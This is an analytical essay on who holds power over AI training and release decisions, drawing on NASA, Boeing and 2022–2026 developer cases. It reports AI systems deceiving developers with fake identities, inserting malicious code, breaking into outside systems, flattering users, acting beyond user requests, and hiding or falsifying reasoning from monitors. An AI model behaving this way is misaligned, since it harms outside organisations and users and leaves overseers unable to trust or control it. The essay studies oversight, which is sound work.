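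Schuett also thought that AI companies should generally avoid giving the checking role to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams. He preferred a risk management team, with the chief risk officer solely accountable for the process. This would prevent confusion over who is in charge of checking. But at many developers, the safety team may be the only people apart from the builders who can tell whether a hacking test is any good. Without that team's help, a chief risk officer would have to rely on the builders' figures.

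Little evidence shows that the three lines model makes companies safer. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence he cited was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. This finding concerns only auditing and relies on managers' perceptions of risk.

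The critics he cited complain more specifically that companies reward builders for profit, that the checkers are too close to the builders and often lack the skill to challenge them, and that the checkers may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show. They also say that when several people share responsibility, none of them really takes it. Schuett replied that the results depend mostly on how a company applies the model. That is probably true, and HBOS is an example of a company that applied it badly, but it also means that a developer can't claim much credit just for adopting the model.

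### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI tries to combine builders' responsibility for safety with several vetoes. The guidelines apply to training runs, months before anyone decides whether to release a model.

A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI wants one earlier, before it starts or continues reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The company had good reason to worry about this stage. In August it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin. In September it paused again after its AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

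A Chinese account of the guidelines, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It explains how the team will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, how it will confine the model, and how it will monitor it. For example, the team should look for faulty exercises on which the model could get a high score by cheating.
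2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Staff also need a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.
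5. The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in that leader's performance review.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check whether it is true. After a serious incident, OpenAI wants to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish what it learned. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, the Australian government had already said that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system.

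The dissenting report takes little work and is probably useful, because a training team that has spent months on a plan will struggle to see its faults. The dissenter should come from a different team, since a colleague on the same one has the same deadline and perhaps the same bonus. Dissenters also need to know they won't be punished. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, someone about to write that a vice-president's training run is dangerous might now hesitate.

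The vetoes would give the head of safety more power over training than the safety staff have over release, where OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) only lets them make recommendations. The head of safety could stop a training run in June, but if nobody vetoed the run and the finished model looked dangerous in October, the safety staff could only advise against launching it. It would be odd for the rewritten framework to keep this difference, because a release gives millions of strangers access to the model, which makes the case for a veto at least as strong there.

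In the earlier example with invented numbers, each reviewer approved 90% of harmless models and 30% of dangerous ones. If the same rates apply to training runs, three independent reviewers, each with a veto, would let through 73% of the harmless runs and just under 3% of the dangerous ones.

But these three reviewers are not independent. They all read the same safety case, and the head of safety now reports to the vice-president of research and safety, as *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* pointed out. If that vice-president sits on the review and the head of safety never vetoes a run that the boss supports, the head of safety's veto adds nothing. The other two reviewers would then let through 9% of the dangerous runs, three times as many as three independent reviewers would.

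Performance reviews are the part of the guidelines closest to pure line ownership, but they are weaker than they sound. Suppose a research vice-president gets a $300,000 bonus for finishing a training run on time and another $300,000 for avoiding a serious incident. Postponing the run costs the vice-president $300,000 for certain. Going ahead with a 2% chance of an incident costs $6,000 on average. Even if an incident also cost them a job worth $5 million, the average loss would be only $106,000.

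A bigger penalty doesn't help much when disasters are rare and the manager doesn't expect one. A review would do more good if it judged things that happen every month, such as how fast the team acknowledges alerts, whether it finished the safety case before starting a run, and whether it properly answered anyone who dissented.

The people who build a model can also misjudge it, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. The company's chief scientist, who admitted that mistake, is one of the people who would hold a veto. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told *MIT Technology Review* that the break-ins were accidents during testing and had happened on his watch. He deserves credit for not blaming anyone else, but his statement would mean more if outsiders knew whether anyone had lost pay over the break-ins.

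### What OpenAI has adopted since September

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and presented the guidelines as a first version. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), said the reviewers *should* have vetoes. Both reports noted that OpenAI was still putting its recommendations into practice.

The technical parts have moved fastest. According to *Media Monitor*, by the end of September OpenAI was monitoring all its training runs and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety. On 18 November it described its safeguards, from training to release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the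 work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

An automatic stop is in some ways better than a veto because nobody needs the courage to use it. But it works only for dangers that someone has set up the monitoring system to detect, while a reviewer can refuse a run because the whole plan seems unwise.

The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November could check some of this. OpenAI's protocols for them include a secure place to work on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods matter because an assessor who hopes for a job at the company has the same problem as Dalton's staff officers.

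By early December, there was still no public sign that the three vetoes were in force, that anyone had used one, or that a research leader's performance review had suffered because of a poor safety case. An employee could find out by asking to see the signatures on the latest safety case and the dissenting report that went with it.

OpenAI has proposed that developers adopt shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. If each developer's research head decided whether it had passed, the shared limits would be another form of line ownership.

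### NASA's managers and the power to waive the rules

The managers of NASA's space shuttle programme answered for its safety and no doubt wanted their astronauts to come home, but two crews still died. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 after engineers at the company that made its boosters had advised against launching in cold weather. The engineers couldn't veto the launch, which is why Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, used the disaster to argue that AI developers should need sign-offs from several people.

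*Columbia* is the better test of line ownership because the accident's investigators looked closely at who held which powers. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the shuttle's fuel tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures, although NASA's design rules did not allow it. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, they asked for an analysis but let its deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight.

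NASA's shuttle programme managers controlled both the launch schedule and the waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a technical requirement. NASA wanted to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and a screensaver at the agency counted down the days. The programme had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had gone ten years without review.

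While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, and managers did not follow up. A serious finding about foam would have delayed the next launch, which the manager chairing the mission team was helping to prepare. The safety staff attended the meetings but said little. Their department depended on the shuttle programme for funding and couldn't do its own detailed analyses.

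The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Programme managers would continue to run the programme, but they could no longer waive its technical requirements themselves.

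NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. Disputes can go up to the agency's administrator. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam on parts of its tank might still break off. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They put their objections in writing but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

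One safe flight can't show that Griffin was right, because most such gambles succeed. But everyone knew who had refused, what they feared and who had overruled them. In 2003, by contrast, the engineers' worries had dropped out of the discussion between one meeting and the next.

The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without losing another crew. This is only weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three even if nothing had improved. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so the safety record can't be credited to the technical authority alone. The investigators' account of how managers came to accept the foam is much stronger evidence than the 22 safe flights.

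An AI developer grants a waiver whenever it launches a model that failed a test, skipped one or has a weaker filter than the developer's rules require. A research head who answers for everything else can still do great damage with the power to grant waivers. A useful check is to see who signed the last ten. If one executive both signed them and set the launch dates, the developer has the same arrangement NASA had in 2003.

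### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has approved many of the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new design, and the law allows it to delegate the work. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

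This case should be a good test of the argument from knowledge, because the people making the safety decisions were experienced engineers who knew the aircraft. The FAA would also find it hard to manage without them. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. A congressional committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault of this kind and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency.

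The committee also published figures from a survey that Boeing had carried out in 2016 among the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf:

| Answer in Boeing's 2016 survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Perceived undue pressure | 39% |
| Worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure | 29% |

In 2021 the FAA did its own survey of 32 of these employees, and about a third reported similar problems. Neither survey can show that pressure caused the crashes, and some who felt it may have resisted. Still, 39% is alarming for people who were given the job so that they could say no to their employer.

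The 737 MAX disaster also weakens the argument from blame. It cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to get the design right. But its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, left with about $62 million when he lost his job in December 2019, while shareholders and the passengers' families suffered far greater losses than he did.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work and to provide advisers those employees can consult. Supervisors who interfere with the employees can now face civil penalties. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It gave part of that power back in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

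Boeing also reorganised the management of the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel concluded that the change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but hadn't removed them, because managers could still punish people through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing furloughs first.

A developer that places safety testers inside its product teams should expect the same trouble. The safety lead, rather than the head of product, should therefore set the testers' pay and decide which of them to lay off first if the company cuts jobs.

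## Checking which releases were held and who held them

A developer's record of releasing or holding particular models is better evidence of its safety team's power than any policy document, but it takes some care to interpret. Companies usually announce that "we" decided to launch or hold a model, and "we" could mean the safety team, the chief executive or the board.

### Five questions for each case

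1. Who objected, and did they object before the launch or after it?
2. Who made the decision?
3. What did the delay cost, or what would it have cost?
4. Did anyone outside the company force the decision?
5. Could the safety team have stopped the release alone?

The decision-maker is the person who could have decided otherwise, and may not be the person who explained the decision to reporters. If the company doesn't name anyone, the best guess comes from its written rules, and is worth labeling as a guess.

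Companies rarely publish the sales they lost by delaying a release. A reader can roughly gauge the loss from the length of the delay, whether the company had already promised a date, and whether a rival had a similar model on sale.

For the last question, it helps to imagine that the chief executive badly wanted to launch. If the release would then have gone ahead, the case is evidence about the chief executive's judgment but little evidence about the safety team's power.

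### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such uses first, but it had not approved this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run the test without the board's approval.

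The joint board's members raised no objection before the test because they weren't asked. Their agreement was required on paper, but Microsoft had the model on its own servers and could start the test without a signature. The board had nobody in the position of the payments clerk, who won't release money without finance's agreement.

Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it learned of the test. Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to the public in February 2023, and within days limited the length of conversations because the chatbot was insulting and threatening people.

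OpenAI's directors were no better informed. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, an employee told a director about the Indian test in a corridor after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that when Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof, she found approval for only one. Anyone checking whether a safety body approved a launch should ask for a dated record of the approval.

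### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, after users had posted many examples on social media.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so they had only their impressions to support their concern. The company relied on the test and trial results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong call.

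The figures were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with them. A trial that measures whether users like the model has the same weakness, so it was unlikely to catch this fault.

OpenAI would have lost little by delaying the release. It had no launch event to cancel, and ChatGPT would have kept running on the previous version. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people using the new version were more likely to come back the next day, which gave the company some reason to hurry. The testers still lost the argument, although OpenAI had far less at stake than the $200 million in the earlier worked example.

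The written powers of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would not have helped, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't cover flattery.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early, to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model, and to build tests for flattery.

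The promise to block launches on testers' impressions is the most valuable of these, because it rules out the argument the company used to overrule the testers in April. But the account did not name the person who gives the approval or decides whether an impression is strong enough to block a launch. The testers could still only advise, though the company had committed itself to taking their advice more seriously.

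### The August 2026 training pause

OpenAI held up work on Astra about a month before releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company said it had concluded this the night before, based on test results and expert assessments.

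Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government does not seem to have forced the decision.

The wider pause in training came from two worries at once, Astra's abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face by another OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several separate stoppages:

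- Straight after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.
- The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered its latest models intended for release, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller ones had produced more evidence.
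- It left much of the work on Astra paused until staff could move it to more secure systems, and moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety.

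Fortune also noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. This makes the August pause the best example so far of a written rule coming before an expensive hold. The rule was probably not the only cause, since OpenAI's model had just broken into another company, which gave OpenAI plenty of other reasons to pause and review its security. OpenAI also decided for itself how much to pause, and some training on Astra continued because it already met the new security standard.

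When a rule of this kind works, the important power is declaring that a model has reached the threshold. A safety team has much more power if its finding automatically starts a pause than if it only starts a discussion. OpenAI attributed the finding on Astra to the company as a whole, and the safety staff probably couldn't have started the pause against Altman's wishes.

They did gain a smaller power to pause work. If OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to prove that the activity is dangerous. If an unanswered objection from the safety team paused a launch in the same way, the team would have something close to a veto.

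### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released it two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days.

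OpenAI released the model with safeguards and limits on access. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. It reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work by people defending their own systems. Someone's objections, or the expectation of them, had made the product safer but less useful before it went on sale.

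The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reportedly cleared the launch. That could mean the directors voted to approve it, or only that they heard a briefing and didn't object, which is all OpenAI's rules require. The minutes would show which. A director who wanted to judge the committee's work would also ask whether its members had seen the SAG's recommendation and how many days they had to read it.

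Later tests gave some reason to doubt the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into public software projects. It attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so these results may exaggerate what it would do elsewhere, but the institute's Robert Kirk said it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

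### Restricted launches of Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair faults in their software. The public evidence supports Anthropic's stated reason. The research group Epoch AI reviewed that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though it was less clear that the model was better at finding them.

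No rule seems to have forced Anthropic to hold the model. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would most likely have made the decision. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It continued to withhold public access to such a model without those safeguards. Mythos Preview was still restricted at the start of October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

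In June, as Hürriyet Daily News also reported, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable models that it had already made public. This is the clearest of the 2026 cases in which an outside party forced the result. It is not evidence about the safety team's own power, because Anthropic had already decided to launch.

On 30 September, Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts at first. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get the model once Google was convinced it was robust enough.

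On 13 October, after a thirteen-day wait, Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Thirteen days is long enough to fix a few weaknesses found by expert testers, but a cautious software company might allow about as long for an ordinary staged launch. One of the governance councils in Google's framework may have decided when to open access, but Kavukcuoglu, who announced both steps, is an executive whose job is to build models.

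### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

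OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its annual event for developers, and Jackson noted that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept the underlying model and continued working on its faults. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all the models it had compared. The hold therefore kept OpenAI's best model off the market for between two and seven weeks. At the imaginary developer's $200 million a month, that delay would cost roughly $100 million to $300 million.

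Jain's prominence suggests that the safety team's results decided the matter. The reasons she gave were about alignment tests, which her team was responsible for, and OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI seems to have kept that promise nearly 17 months later, when doing so had become expensive.

The head of safety systems had no written power to cancel the launch; that decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. The safety team most likely had real authority without formal authority. Its evidence was good, and leadership was ready to believe it after spending August dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody outside the company can say what would have happened if Altman had seen the same results and wanted to launch anyway.

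### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, but news reports differed on what it would delay. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay of at least six weeks in training the latest model. Both reports can be true, since a model that finishes training later also launches later. The difference still matters because a company that pauses only releases can keep training a dangerous model and using it internally.

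Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. There was therefore no public refusal to override. The chief executive announced the delay and plainly wanted it, and no law required it.

A safety team could have held the chief executive to the commitments that Anthropic softened in February. The November pause gives the team much less to rely on, because a chief executive can end a voluntary pause at any time.

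### Who decided

| Case | Who announced or explained it | Length of the hold | Outside pressure | Could the safety team have stopped the release alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft, after a former OpenAI employee spoke out | None | None known | The joint safety board could on paper, but nobody asked it |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI as a company | None; withdrawal began after three days | Users' complaints, after the launch | No; testers could only advise |
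| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic as a company | Still restricted in October | None known | Probably not, though the RSO might have refused approval |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI as a company; the SSC reportedly cleared it | 27 days from first warning to release | None known; OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Head of safety systems | OpenAI never released this version | None known | No |
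| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Chief AI architect | 13 days | None known; early government access was voluntary | Unclear; a governance council may have had to approve |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Chief executive | At least six weeks for training | Critics, but no order | Unclear; the chief executive wanted the hold |

No public statement about these cases appears to describe a safety team stopping a launch that the company's chief executive wanted. No company appears to have admitted that its chief executive overrode a formal refusal in 2026. The closest case to an override is the GPT-4o update, where the testers had expressed doubts but had no right to refuse.

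The boards almost never appear in the public record of held releases. The SSC reportedly allowed GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any case in which the committee used its power to halt a release. That power may still have value, but someone who joins OpenAI's safety team expecting the directors to step in would be relying on something they have not yet done in public.

The holds show that large developers will sometimes give up weeks of sales because of test results, which many people doubted before August 2026. But a safety team needs a veto for times when the chief executive is not worried, and the public cases include no clear test of such a veto.

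### Refusals and repairs that outsiders never see

A company has no general duty to announce that it decided against a launch it never promised. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. If OpenAI had dropped the model in July, before anyone outside the company expected it, the public might never have heard of it.

Repairs are even harder to see. Suppose a developer makes 12 releases in a year and its safety team objects to four of them. Engineers fix three of the models before the formal review, and the chief executive launches the fourth despite the objection. Outsiders see 12 launches and no refusals, as they would if the team had never objected. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's hacking tools are public because OpenAI chose to explain them, but if engineers strengthen a filter after an internal objection without announcing it,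 there is no public record of the change.

An employee or director can work around this problem by keeping a log of objections that records the date of each one, the model version, the danger, who answered it and what changed afterward. Ten entries would be better evidence than all the press releases discussed here. The company could publish the entries a year later, when they would no longer help a competitor or a hacker.

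### Holds that also suit the business

Some holds can be explained without any concern for safety. A company may be short of chips, the model may not be very good, or a small exclusive launch may make everyone else want the product more. Critics have suspected such motives since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months and some researchers called it a publicity stunt. In July 2025, Altman delayed an open-weight model to run more safety tests on the same day that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, so he had both a safety reason and a competitive reason to wait.

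Anthropic's November pause is open to the same suspicion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public only 11 days earlier, as Ortutay reported, so it could afford to wait. It was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The rise in the share price doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, but it does make the pause weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if holding a model hurt the company.

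Talk of danger can be bad for business, though. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings, although another investor found them credible. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra to attract attention, and pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI must have known this when it made the announcement.

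A reasonable test is whether the company gave up something it visibly wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra passes easily, because OpenAI had a planned release, an event the next day and customers threatening to leave. The August training pause probably passes too, since it delayed research that OpenAI's next products depended on. Argon fails, because Google lost less than two weeks and gained considerable publicity. Mythos Preview falls in between, because Anthropic gave up sales of a finished model to the general public but gained grateful customers among the organisations it chose.

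### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and, in some internal tests, difficult or impossible to contain. Some thought researchers could fix this. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, which goes much further than holding a model for a few weeks.

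Employees who knew what releasing these models would involve told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. Several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the story doesn't show that most staff think this way. Still, in the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied the doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

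Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. A safety team's decision to refuse a release is only as reliable as its tests, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass every one. The team would then have no grounds for a veto, even if nobody could override it.

The other worry is that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. A power over releases wouldn't cover such a model, and Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies do this, the safety team will also need the right to refuse internal use and training. Outsiders would also lose most of the evidence used in this section, because companies don't announce the launch of a model they keep internal.

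### Whether a company should decide at all

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but found it alarming that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A developer earns more when it has the best model on the market, so it always has a reason to judge its new models safe enough. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to keep its models from attacking outside organisations, and had been slow to tell Australian officials about the health-care breach. Even if OpenAI kept behaving well, its competitors might not. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

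The point about competitors is the most convincing because no internal reform can address it. Even if OpenAI's safety team held a dangerous model indefinitely, the public would be no safer if Meta or SpaceXAI released a similar one the next month. Competition also makes it harder to refuse a release, as it did for the imaginary developer whose rival was about to launch. A rule that applied to every developer would let a safety team refuse without losing customers to a competitor.

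The 2026 cases give less support to the idea that officials would decide better. Judging by the public statements, OpenAI's own tests found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra and the dangerous hacking ability in Astra. The UK's institute also found worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, but published its results more than three weeks after the launch. A government that made the final decision would need to see a model earlier, and would still depend heavily on company staff to tell it where to look.
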